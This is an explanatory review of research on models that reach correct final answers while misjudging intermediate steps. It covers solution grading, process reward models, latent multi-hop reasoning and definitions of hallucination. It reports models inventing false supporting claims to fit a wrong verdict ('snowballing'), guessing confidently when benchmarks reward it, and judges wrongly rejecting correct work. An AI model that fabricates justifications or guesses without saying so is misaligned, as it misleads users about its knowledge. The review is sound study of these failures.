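Most of these flaws do not involve a false statement. Every line can be true in a solution with shuffled or missing steps, so a model that accepts such a solution has not accepted anything that contradicts its own answer. The grading task measures whether a model enforces a standard of good reasoning rather than whether it can judge if a particular step is true.

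Some low scores may reflect disagreement about that standard. When GPT-5.4 gave full marks to a shuffled solution, it commented that the order was not ideal but found no real logical flaw. A teacher might take the same view. The instructions included a shuffled solution with a grade of 1, so the model departed from the rules it was given, but it did notice the order.

The standard for missing steps was less clear. The grading scale mentioned logical leaps, but none of the six example grades was explained by a missing step. People were close to chance on these solutions too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of reasoning about images, also found that both people and models had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or invented details.

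The strict standard doesn't explain everything. Sun and colleagues also prompted the open models to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if the answer was right. The models still accepted many flawed solutions.

The controls don't show whether models caught the solutions with wrong answers because the answers were wrong or because the mistakes were easier to see. Those solutions contained ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, while the solutions with right answers contained gaps and disorder. A closer test of step judgements would use false steps that cancel out, such as "3 × 7 = 24, 24 − 5 = 16". Both steps are false but the final answer is right, so a model that accepts either step has misjudged it.

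### Process reward models

Process reward models are trained specifically to judge steps, so we might expect their scores to depend less on the final answer. Developers use these scores to train other models or to choose between solutions.

Sun and colleagues tested several models that check solutions step by step. They counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5 or, for one model that writes out its checks, if that model's verdict was "incorrect". Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 94% of the flawed solutions that reached wrong answers but only 68% of those that reached right answers. It caught 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. It also rejected 21% of the sound solutions.

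The model's scores support the doubt about the controls. In solutions with wrong answers, at least one step had typically scored below 0.5 before the halfway point. The model scores each step using only the text up to that step, so it had usually found a mistake before it reached the wrong answer.

The way developers label training data may explain some of the failures. Writing a label for every step by hand is expensive, so they often have a language model continue the solution many times from a given step t and calculate:

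score(t) = continuations that reach the correct answer ÷ all continuations

This score measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. Suppose a solution begins "Three boxes of 7 pens hold 24 pens". A strong model may correct the mistake and still reach the right answer, 16, so the false step gets a high score. A true step can get a low score if the rest of the problem is so hard that most continuations fail.

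Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of these scores in *Hard2Verify*. They asked experts to label 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad-level problems, then compared the labels with yes/no verdicts from 29 models. The largest process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had a balanced accuracy of 56%, while GPT-5 had 87%.

### Rejecting a true step

Most of the results so far concern models accepting false claims or bad arguments. Answer confirmation can't easily explain the opposite error, such as denying that the boxes hold 21 pens, because a right answer should make a model more willing to accept the working. Several studies measured how often models reject correct work.

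Pandit and colleagues' yes/no verdicts are the closest to step judgements. They report the ordinary average, A, of a model's accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, and also the harmonic mean, H, which is lower when the two accuracies differ. Together these give both accuracies:

A ± √(A² − AH)

For GPT-4.1, the formula gives accuracies of 98% and 14%. Weak models marked nearly every step as correct, so GPT-4.1 must have rejected about 2% of the correct steps and caught 14% of the wrong ones. For GPT-5, the formula gives 94% and 79% but doesn't show which is the accuracy on correct steps, so GPT-5 rejected either about 6% or about 21% of the correct steps.

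Models reject correct solutions more often on harder problems. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, asked models to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. Qwen3-8B wrongly reported an error in 4% of correct solutions to primary-school problems and 27% of correct solutions to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. These rates are per solution, so the rate per step would be lower.

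Some rejections came from treating matters of style as errors. For example, Qwen3-8B rejected a solution that correctly gave the sides of a rectangle as 4 and 5 yards because of which side the solution called the length. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly attributes its judges' wrong rejections to checking the wrong things, and their wrong acceptances to checking too little.

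A general tendency to reject steps also contributes to these failures. Zhou and colleagues found that the model's activations already showed a tendency to accept or reject a step just before it began writing about that step. They could make Qwen3-8B stricter or more lenient by shifting those activations. At the best settings, making it more lenient cut wrongful rejections of correct solutions by 57%, and making it stricter cut wrongful acceptances by 33%. When applied to every solution, each change tended to increase the other kind of error.

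Prompts can have a similar effect. When the researchers told the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to be more critical, the share of correct solutions it accepted on one set of competition problems fell from 84% to 58%. Its success at locating errors rose only from 14.5% to 18%.

Some rejections that are scored as mistakes are correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed cases in which models rejected proofs that human annotators had labelled correct. In most of the rejections by GPT-5 mini and stronger models, the model had found serious errors that the annotators had missed. Many smaller models, however, rejected proofs without good reason.

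Even a model that rarely accepts wrong answers can reject many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of incorrect responses but rejected 39% of correct ones.

None of these rates measures contradictions, because the researchers did not check whether each judge could solve the problems. The grades from Sun and colleagues allow a rough estimate. GPT 6 Astra gave less than full marks to 9.5% of the sound solutions and failed to solve at most 5.3% of the same problems. So on at least 4.2% of the problems, it reached the right answer but marked down a sound solution. Some of those solutions may have had real gaps, and a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean the model called a step false.

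## Correct answers reached without the intermediate step

A model that answers 16 to the pens problem may never have calculated that the boxes hold 21 pens. If so, its correct answer is no evidence that it can judge a statement about those 21 pens.

Skipping the intermediate step explains how a model that gets the step wrong can still get the whole problem right. It doesn't fully explain a contradiction, because a model that reached 16 without doing the multiplication may still do it correctly when a user asks about the boxes.

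### Remembered answers and surface cues

The simplest way for a model to skip the intermediate step is to recall the answer. If the pens problem appeared in the training data with its solution, the model can reproduce the answer, 16, without doing any arithmetic.

A model can also reach the correct answer by matching a surface cue, such as a name that often appears near the answer. Suppose a user asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model that ignores the Olympics and names her home country will also be right.

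A model's reliance on surface cues is easiest to notice when its answer is wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, asked LLaMA-2 7B for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia. The expected answer was England, where football originated, but the model answered Italy, Chinaglia's own country. In another of their examples, a model gives "France" as the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. That is wrong, because Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American, but the same cue would lead to the correct answer for Arsène Lupin, a fictional French thief whose creator was also French.

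In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for cues by deleting part of the prompt. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a model should complete with "Yoko Ono". If it gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it may not be identifying the performer, John Lennon. Filters of this kind removed 10% to 14% of 82,020 prompts, depending on the model. The share of correct answers that came from cues could be much higher, because the 82,020 include prompts that the models couldn't complete correctly.

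In direct computation, the network learns a mapping that works for many inputs, such as from films to their directors' birth years, and applies it with no detectable representation of the director. This doesn't depend on having seen a particular question or on a cue that happens to point to the right answer.

### Looking for the director

Khandelwal and Pavlick used 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)) to look for direct computation. Each task requires applying a function f to an input x, then a function g to the result.

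| Task | x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antonym, then Spanish** | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| **Director, then birth year** | *Cape Fear* | Martin Scorsese | 1942 |
| **Add 100, then double** | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |

Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, without describing the task. The model had to answer immediately.

To see whether f(x) appeared along the way, the researchers used the logit lens. At the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the network's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that calculation to earlier layers, as if the network had stopped there. If "authentic" has the highest score in a layer, its reciprocal rank there is 1. The reciprocal rank is 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth. The researchers used the highest reciprocal rank in any layer to measure how visible the step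 was.

The main analysis covered Llama 3 3B, a small model, on the 12 tasks where it had solved enough examples. The English antonym appeared clearly before its Spanish translation in the antonym task, but the director never became visible before the birth year in the film task. Scores were mostly at the extremes, with 82% of examples either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

The model was only slightly more accurate on tasks where the intermediate step was more visible. Visibility accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22), and with 12 tasks, a relationship that weak could easily be due to chance. So the model could reach correct answers with or without a visible step.

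A better predictor of visibility was the geometry of the model's representations. A network represents each input x as a list of numbers, e(x), and has another list, u(y), for each possible answer y. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding the same list v to every input would lead to roughly the right answer:

e(x) + v ≈ u(y)

If a shift v works for films and birth years, the network could in principle get from one to the other without identifying the director. The researchers estimated v from 100 examples of each task and tested it on the rest. Across tasks, the better v worked, the less visible the intermediate step was (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave r² values between 0.61 and 0.75. These correlations don't show that the networks actually use such a shift.

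The researchers included only examples in which the model could also solve each step separately. They therefore found models that knew a step but didn't visibly use it, and couldn't have found contradictions, which require the model to get the step wrong. If a model can reach 1942 without identifying Scorsese, though, it could presumably also do so while being wrong about who directed *Cape Fear*.

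### Knowing the steps but failing the whole

If a model can answer a whole question without using the intermediate steps, being able to solve those steps shouldn't guarantee a correct answer. The compositionality gap, in which a model can solve every step but fails the whole task, is consistent with this. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed the whole task in 20% to 100% of the examples where it could solve every step. It was no more likely to complete the whole task correctly in tasks where it could solve the steps more often.

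Larger models and reasoning models do better, but the gap remains. Besides the Llama and OpenAI results described earlier, Khandelwal and Pavlick report these figures:

| Model | Failed the whole after solving every step |
|---|---|
| **OLMo 2, smallest (1B)** | 74% |
| **OLMo 2, largest (32B)** | 49% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning** | 41% |
| **DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning** | 31% |

Part of this gap comes from the prompts, which left the models to work out the task from examples. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

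The gap also tends to widen with more steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on questions with two to four steps. Its counts imply that Llama 3 8B failed 41% of the two-step questions for which it could recall every fact, and 59% of the three-step and four-step ones. For GPT-J, from 2021, the figures were 56% for two steps, 73% for three and 81% for four.

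### An undetected step may still exist

The main objection to direct computation is that the intermediate step may occur in a form the researchers' tools can't read. Researchers use the logit lens to look for the first token of the intermediate result, which for Scorsese is probably "Martin" or part of it. But to find his birth year, a network only has to identify him, and it could represent him in a way that doesn't raise the score of "Martin".

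Khandelwal and Pavlick also tried a version of Patchscopes, which copies activations into a separate prompt that leads the model to put their content into words. The general pattern was similar, but the r² for the geometric predictor fell from 0.65 to 0.30, so how strongly geometry predicts the use of an intermediate step depends on the method used to detect it.

The researchers also used activation patching. They copied the activations where the antonym was most visible from a run on one word's antonym in German into a run on a different word's antonym in Spanish. This made the original Spanish answer much less likely and the Spanish antonym of the first word somewhat more likely, so the visible step does affect the answer. The effects were generally smaller in examples without a visible step. However, they chose where to insert the activations using examples with visible steps. If the model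 represents the step elsewhere in the other examples, this test would underestimate its effect.

Biran and colleagues used one such tool, Patchscopes, on prompts that models had completed correctly. It found the intermediate result, such as John Lennon, in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. But it found the final answer in only 71% to 86%, even though the model went on to write it. So when Patchscopes doesn't find John Lennon, that is weak evidence that the network never represented him.

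A prompt's layout can also make a step easier to see. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to. When the models had to answer immediately, the logit lens showed the sum clearly but the two atomic numbers only weakly. When a row of dots separated the question from the answer, both atomic numbers became readable in the activations at the dots, followed by the sum. However, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only from 21% to 24%.

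The dots may have given the model room for steps it would otherwise have skipped, but results from another task, a chain of equations, suggest that they partly made existing steps easier to see. In that task, the intermediate values appeared in the same order with and without dots. Without dots, they appeared in successive layers at the position where the model gave its answer, while with dots they were spread across the dots.

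Brauer and colleagues recovered between 82% and 94% of the intermediate values at the dots by combining the logit lens with an AI model that interpreted its output. When they copied the activations at the dots from one question into another, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time in a task that involved adding a number to a single fact. The model therefore used information in these activations.

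Better tools may reveal steps that the logit lens misses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects, on average over many texts, the words a model is likely to produce. Researchers can therefore use it to read layers where the logit lens gives meaningless results. On Brauer and colleagues' sums, though, the two methods performed about equally well.

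The Anthropic research also supports the idea that models can do without intermediate steps. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the Jacobian lens detects, the model could still make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. It might still make a familiar link between a film and a birth year, for example, but fail at a new problem with several steps.

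In arithmetic, the model may also use a different intermediate step from the expected one. To add 100 to 922 and double the result, it can get 1022 and then double it, or it can double 922 to get 1844 and then add 200. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both, but they note that models may use methods they didn't consider. So in the pens problem, failing to find 21 wouldn't show that the model went straight from the question to 16.

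### Evidence that models use hidden steps

Research from 2024 had already found signs that models work through intermediate steps internally, at least on some questions. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied LLaMA-2 models with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested each step separately:

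- **Finding the singer:** Does mentioning "Superstition" rather than another song, such as "Thriller", make Stevie Wonder's name more prominent in the activations? It did in about 70% of cases.
- **Using the singer:** Does making his name more prominent bring the model's answer closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother? It did in about 60% of cases.

The two effects occurred together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the average gives little sign that the two steps were linked. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question. In up to 23% of the 52 types, the effects occurred together more than 80% of the time. Some of the researchers later extended this work to questions chosen to rule out shortcuts.

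Li, Jiang and colleagues found more direct evidence by removing the intermediate result from the activations in LLaMA-2 7B and another small model. This made the correct final answer less likely, so the models were using the intermediate result.

Biran and colleagues proposed that models sometimes reach the intermediate result too late. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate result, such as John Lennon, first became readable around layer 9 of 32 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it got the whole question wrong despite having learned both facts. By then, the model may have passed the only layers where the fact about Lennon's wife is available.

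To test this, the researchers copied activations from a later layer back to an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use them. This produced the correct answer in up to 66% of the failures. That figure is an upper limit on how often lateness was the cause, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any of them worked. Bertolazzi and colleagues similarly found that small models work out a sum too late to use it when checking a solution.

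Liu and colleagues dispute the view that a model finds one fact after another in successive layers. They used Patchscopes on questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. With two-step questions, the intermediate result appeared first, as expected. With four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer first became readable around layer 4 on average, and the result of the first step around layer 6. A model that worked strictly in order would have found the first step's result before the final answer.

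The researchers suggest that the early layers recall many facts related to the question, including possible answers, and later layers select among them. If so, a model may already favour the right answer before it has worked out the steps. The evidence comes from two old, fairly small models, and the researchers acknowledge that Patchscopes can give unreliable readings in early layers. When they repeated the analysis with filters that removed such readings, the final answer still came first in Llama 3's four-step questions.

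Liu and colleagues call it a shortcut when a model answers a whole question correctly but gets one of its steps wrong, which is very close to the contradiction discussed here. However, they analysed only questions where the model knew every step or got the whole question wrong. Biran and colleagues likewise required a correct first step in the successes they studied. Neither experiment shows what happens inside a model when it answers correctly despite getting a step wrong.

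### How much recent models can work out without writing

The models in those studies could do little reasoning before answering. Newer ones can do much more, which makes it less likely that they always rely on shortcuts.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The questions combined largely unrelated facts, so models were unlikely to have seen a whole question before or to find a useful cue in it. Always guessing the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time.

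| Correct without written reasoning | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 31% | 7% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 60% | 34% |

For the two newer models, the prompt also included filler text after the question, a count from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and rejected any reply that included reasoning. He may have missed some of these replies if the service didn't report the reasoning.

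In June 2026, Gould, Ward and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that would take a person roughly three minutes. That length of time had doubled about once a year since 2019.

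In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, all without written reasoning. One set of questions involved an inventor who has a capital city's airport named after him. The model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The simplest version named the city, and the others required the model to identify the city first.

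| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Belgrade** | 100% | 30% |
| **The last capital along the Danube** | 70% | 0% |
| **The last capital along the longest river through Ulm** | 62% | 4% |
| **The last capital along the longest river through Einstein's birthplace** | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell as the questions needed more steps, even though all four versions have the same answer. We would expect this if Astra worked through the steps and could fail at any of them, whereas a model that had memorised the answer might do equally well on every version. The comparison is informal, with 20 or 50 attempts per question, and the longer wording may have caused some of the decline.

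Subramani suggests that Astra benefits from a looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once. Much like Biran and colleagues' transfers between layers, this would give Astra another chance to retrieve a fact that it needed too late in the first pass.

These results make it harder to argue that a current model must have skipped the 21 in the pens problem. But they don't show that a model always uses the steps it can carry out, especially on familiar questions. None of the three studies looked inside the models or asked them to judge the steps.

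### What the explanation predicts

If a model's final answers don't depend on a step, it should judge that step no better when its final answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and misjudges the step in 20 of them. The possible patterns are very different:

| | Wrong judgements among 60 right answers | Wrong judgements among 40 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
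| **Answer unrelated to the step** | 12 | 8 |
| **Answer always needs the step** | 0 | 20 |

Real results will probably fall between these two patterns. One early reading system came close to the first. It got the first part of a question wrong about as often when its overall answer was right as when its overall answer was wrong.

A link between the judgement and the answer wouldn't prove that the model used the step, because both are easier to get right for some questions. For example, a model is more likely to know both the director of a famous film and the director's birth year. An experimenter should therefore compare questions about equally well-known films. Another test is to compare Khandelwal and Pavlick's two kinds of example. If the direct-computation explanation is right, a correct judgement of the step should accompany a correct final answer more often in the examples where the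 step is visible.

The explanation also predicts that a model that has only memorised answers, or learned links between particular names and answers, should fail on a new name even if it knows both of the facts involved. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend. The training text gave the separate facts for everyone, but included facts that combined two steps, such as the birthday of a person's friend, for only some people.

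The models answered up to 97% of single-step questions about the second group correctly, but only 1% to 2% of two-step questions. For people in the first group, the best training method raised two-step accuracy to 76%, even though the final stage of training included no questions about the people tested. Accuracy was 54% with ordinary sentences that stated the friend's birthday without naming the friend, but 2% with sentences that also named the friend. These results are consistent with the models learning to connect a person directly with the answer. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

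These were small models trained on artificial text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, warns that such experiments may not generalise. Results for larger models are more mixed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through extra training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Recent models' answers to Greenblatt's questions show that they can also combine real facts in ways they have probably never seen.

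A model may also fail on unfamiliar names because it identifies the director of an obscure film too late to look up the birth year. Biran and colleagues' method could help distinguish this from a missing step. If copying the later activations back to an earlier layer corrects the answer, the model had probably identified the director. If no transfer helps, a missing step becomes more likely, though the model could still represent the director in a form that the transfer doesn't make usable.

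## Whether a wrong judgement is a hallucination

Many people would say that a model hallucinated if it answered 16 and then denied that the boxes hold 21 pens. Whether they are right depends on which of several meanings of "hallucination" they use.

### What researchers mean by the word

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" in its broadest sense, for any plausible false statement. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". By this standard, every wrong step judgement is a hallucination, since a model that rejects a true step or accepts a false one has said something false.

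Under an older definition, a hallucination is output that departs from a source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces this use to machine translation, where researchers applied the word to translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source doesn't support, even if it is true. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can't be verified from the source. Denying that there are 21 pens is an intrinsic hallucination, because the problem says there are three boxes of 7.

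In a narrower sense, a hallucination is a confident guess that a model makes because it lacks knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation and notes that such answers tend to change when someone repeats the question. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

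When the model denies that the boxes hold 21 pens, it is making a guess of this kind only if it doesn't know how many they hold. If it reliably answers 21 to the open question, missing knowledge can't be the reason for the denial. Its final answer of 16 isn't enough to show that it knows there are 21 pens, because it may have reached 16 without using that number. Repeating the true/false question may not reveal whether it is guessing, since a model that guesses but leans strongly towards "false" will give nearly the same reply every time.

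| | A false statement | Contradicts the given text | A guess for lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denies the 21 pens, but answers 21 to the open question** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Denies that Scorsese directed *Cape Fear*, with no text supplied** | Yes | No | Only if it doesn't know the director |
| **Answers that Google dates from 1998, when the text says 2001** | No | Yes | No |

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source of the Google example, also counts a model's failure to retrieve knowledge it ostensibly has as a hallucination, so its definition would include some cases that the guessing definition leaves out.

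Other definitions count different statements as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia. A true sentence about three boxes of pens would probably count, but an outdated fact that the model still accepts might not. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, includes a "logical" type among failures of faithfulness. This type comes closest to covering the contradiction itself, because the other definitions apply to the judgement regardless of the model's final answer.

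### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues also prove a result from which they argue that generating valid answers is in some sense harder than judging whether answers are valid. If so, a model that can produce 21 should be able to recognise it as valid, which seems to make the contradiction unlikely.

Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Suppose the plausible replies to a question consist of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, where |V| and |E| are the sizes of the sets. The training data contain only valid replies. The argument then runs as follows:

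1. **Make a test.** Half the items are valid replies, drawn as often as they occur in the training data. The other half are errors picked at random from E.
2. **Make a classifier.** It labels a reply "valid" if the language model would generate that reply with a probability above 1/|E|.
3. **Count the errors it accepts.** Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.
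4. **Count the valid replies it rejects.** Their total probability in the training data is twice their share of the test. The model gives all the replies below the threshold about the same total probability as the training data do, with a mismatch of δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid replies, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

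Adding the last two steps gives the bound, where G is the model's rate of generating errors and C is the classifier's error rate:

G ≥ 2C − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose a model has no information about a birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore misclassifies only the valid half of the test, which makes C equal to 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

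### Why the bound allows a wrong verdict

The inequality also implies that if a model rarely generates errors, the classifier must be accurate, provided that δ is small and there are many more errors than valid replies. But the classifier depends on how likely the model is to produce "21", not on what the model answers when asked whether 21 is correct.

Suppose the plausible answers to "How many pens do the boxes hold?" are the numbers from 1 to 100, and the model gives "21" a probability of 90%. The threshold is 1/99, or about 1%, so the classifier accepts 21. The same model might still say "false" 80% of the time when asked whether the boxes hold 21 pens. That question is a different prompt, and the bound doesn't relate the probabilities of its answers to those of the first question. As the grammar experiments showed, a model's probabilities and its replies to direct questions can disagree.

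The classifier is also a poor measure of which answers the model favors. If the model gave "24" a probability of 2%, the classifier would accept both 21 and 24, although the model would almost never answer 24.

The bound is uninformative when applied to the true/false question itself. There is one valid reply and one error, so the threshold is 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the classifier rejects both replies and C is 1/2. The bound becomes G ≥ 1 − 1 − 0, or G ≥ 0, which is true of any error rate.

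Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. With two options, a model's error rate must be at least that of the best classifier obtainable by applying any threshold to any model of the same design. For example, a model that sees only the last two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong half the time if both are equally common. The limit comes from the design, so if some model of that design could judge every step correctly, the theorem sets no minimum error rate for the others.

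The bound is even weaker for the chatbots people use. It is most informative just after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because δ is then usually small. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that models trained further to avoid hallucinations should be poorly calibrated, so δ may be large.

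### Wrong answers with invented support

The best-known experiments on hallucination and self-contradiction, reported in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found nearly the reverse of the pens example. Zhang and colleagues asked yes/no questions that models often got wrong. The models then made false claims to support their wrong answers, but usually labelled those claims false when asked about them in a fresh context. GPT-4's factorisation of 9677, described earlier, is one example.

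There were three tasks, with 500 questions in each:

- **Primes:** Is a certain number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The correct answer was always "yes".
- **Senators:** Did a US senator from a certain state attend a certain university? The correct answer was always "no".
- **Flights:** Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can someone travel from one city to another? The correct answer was always "no".

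In the senator task, GPT-4 answered that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania and identified him as John P. Hale. When asked separately about Hale, it answered that he had gone to Bowdoin College.

| | Primes | Senators | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, 2023: wrong answers** | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| **GPT-4, 2023: false claims recognised** | 93% | 74% | 94% |
| **LLaMA-2 70B: wrong answers** | 50% | 53% | 97% |
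| **LLaMA-2 70B: false claims recognised** | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| **GPT-4, March 2024: wrong answers** | 99% | 53% | 76% |
| **GPT-4, March 2024: false claims recognised** | 97% | 90% | 93% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions need several steps of reasoning, but the models answer "yes" or "no" in their first word, and what they write next tends to agree with it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that couldn't work out the answer and guessed at random would be wrong about half the time. GPT-4's 99% error rate on primes in 2024 shows a strong bias towards "not prime". That is a sensible guess for a random number in this range, since only about 11% are prime, but it fails on a test containing only primes.

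A bias toward answering "no" could also inflate the recognition rates, because all the invented claims were false. On the prime-number task, a model that always said "no" would get the original question wrong and still correctly reject the invented claim. The other two tasks are better evidence of recognition, because the models wrongly said "yes" at first and then correctly said "no" to the invented claim.

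Telling GPT-4 to think step by step cut its average error rate from 83% to 4%, which supports the idea that answering too early caused most of the mistakes. But LLaMA-2's average error rate stayed at about 67%. When the researchers combined three problems in one question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half wrong even with the step-by-step instruction.

In these experiments, the model got the whole question wrong and the separate judgement right, which is the reverse of an answer-judgement contradiction. Both cases show that a model can say something false even when it has the relevant knowledge. Snowballing explains how one mistake leads to another, but it doesn't explain why a model with a correct final answer would misjudge a step.

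It could still explain what comes after the misjudgement. A model that begins with "False" might then write that 3 × 7 is 24 to support that verdict. An experimenter could check by asking for 3 × 7 in a fresh context. If the model answers 21, it probably produced the 24 to fit its verdict, but the reason for the verdict would remain unknown.

### Snowballing in newer models

The evidence from newer models is less direct. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers from open models, including the Qwen3 family, with reasoning switched off. Another AI model searched the web to check each claim. An unsupported claim made the next one more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

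The larger model was still more reliable overall. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported about 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Multiplying these rates by those factors gives the rates after an unsupported claim, which are about 50% for the larger model and 80% for the smallest.

Unsupported claims may also cluster because a model knows less about some parts of a topic. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, but uneven knowledge could still cause clusters within an answer. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities after the first unsupported claim. This removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims, which means many were avoidable, though the stronger model's own knowledge may have helped.

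Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chakrabarti did not test whether the models could recognise their false claims in a fresh context. Newer models also don't always justify a wrong initial judgement. Qwen3-235B, for example, corrected itself in its answer about the crab and the mattress.

### When the label helps

The programmer Simon Willison quotes a complaint that "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless" because people now use it for any error. The broad meaning does have this problem for step judgements. If one model correctly answers 16, another answers 15, and both deny the 21, then both denials count as hallucinations, although only the first model's denial conflicts with its own correct answer.

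The narrower meaning is more useful because it suggests a remedy. If a model answers "no" to "Did Scorsese direct *Cape Fear*?" because it lacks the information, a developer can give it a reference text or train it to answer "I don't know". Neither remedy addresses the fault in a model that already answers "Scorsese" when asked who directed the film.

Even a wrong answer to an open question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations by models trained to follow instructions, the correct answer still had a probability of at least 20% when the model committed to a wrong one. This share rose with model size. However, a probability of 20% may reflect only partial knowledge, and the measure wouldn't work for true/false questions, where a model guessing blindly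 would still give the correct reply a probability of 50%.

Kalai and colleagues' work on scoring offers a better way to look for guesses. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always raises the expected score, and a blind guess on a true/false question gets half a point on average. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is 3 points at t = 0.75.

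An experimenter could add this rule to the question about the 21 pens. If the model switches from "false" to "I don't know", its first answer was probably a guess. If it keeps saying "false", it may still be guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on factual questions with penalties of 3 and 9 points. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

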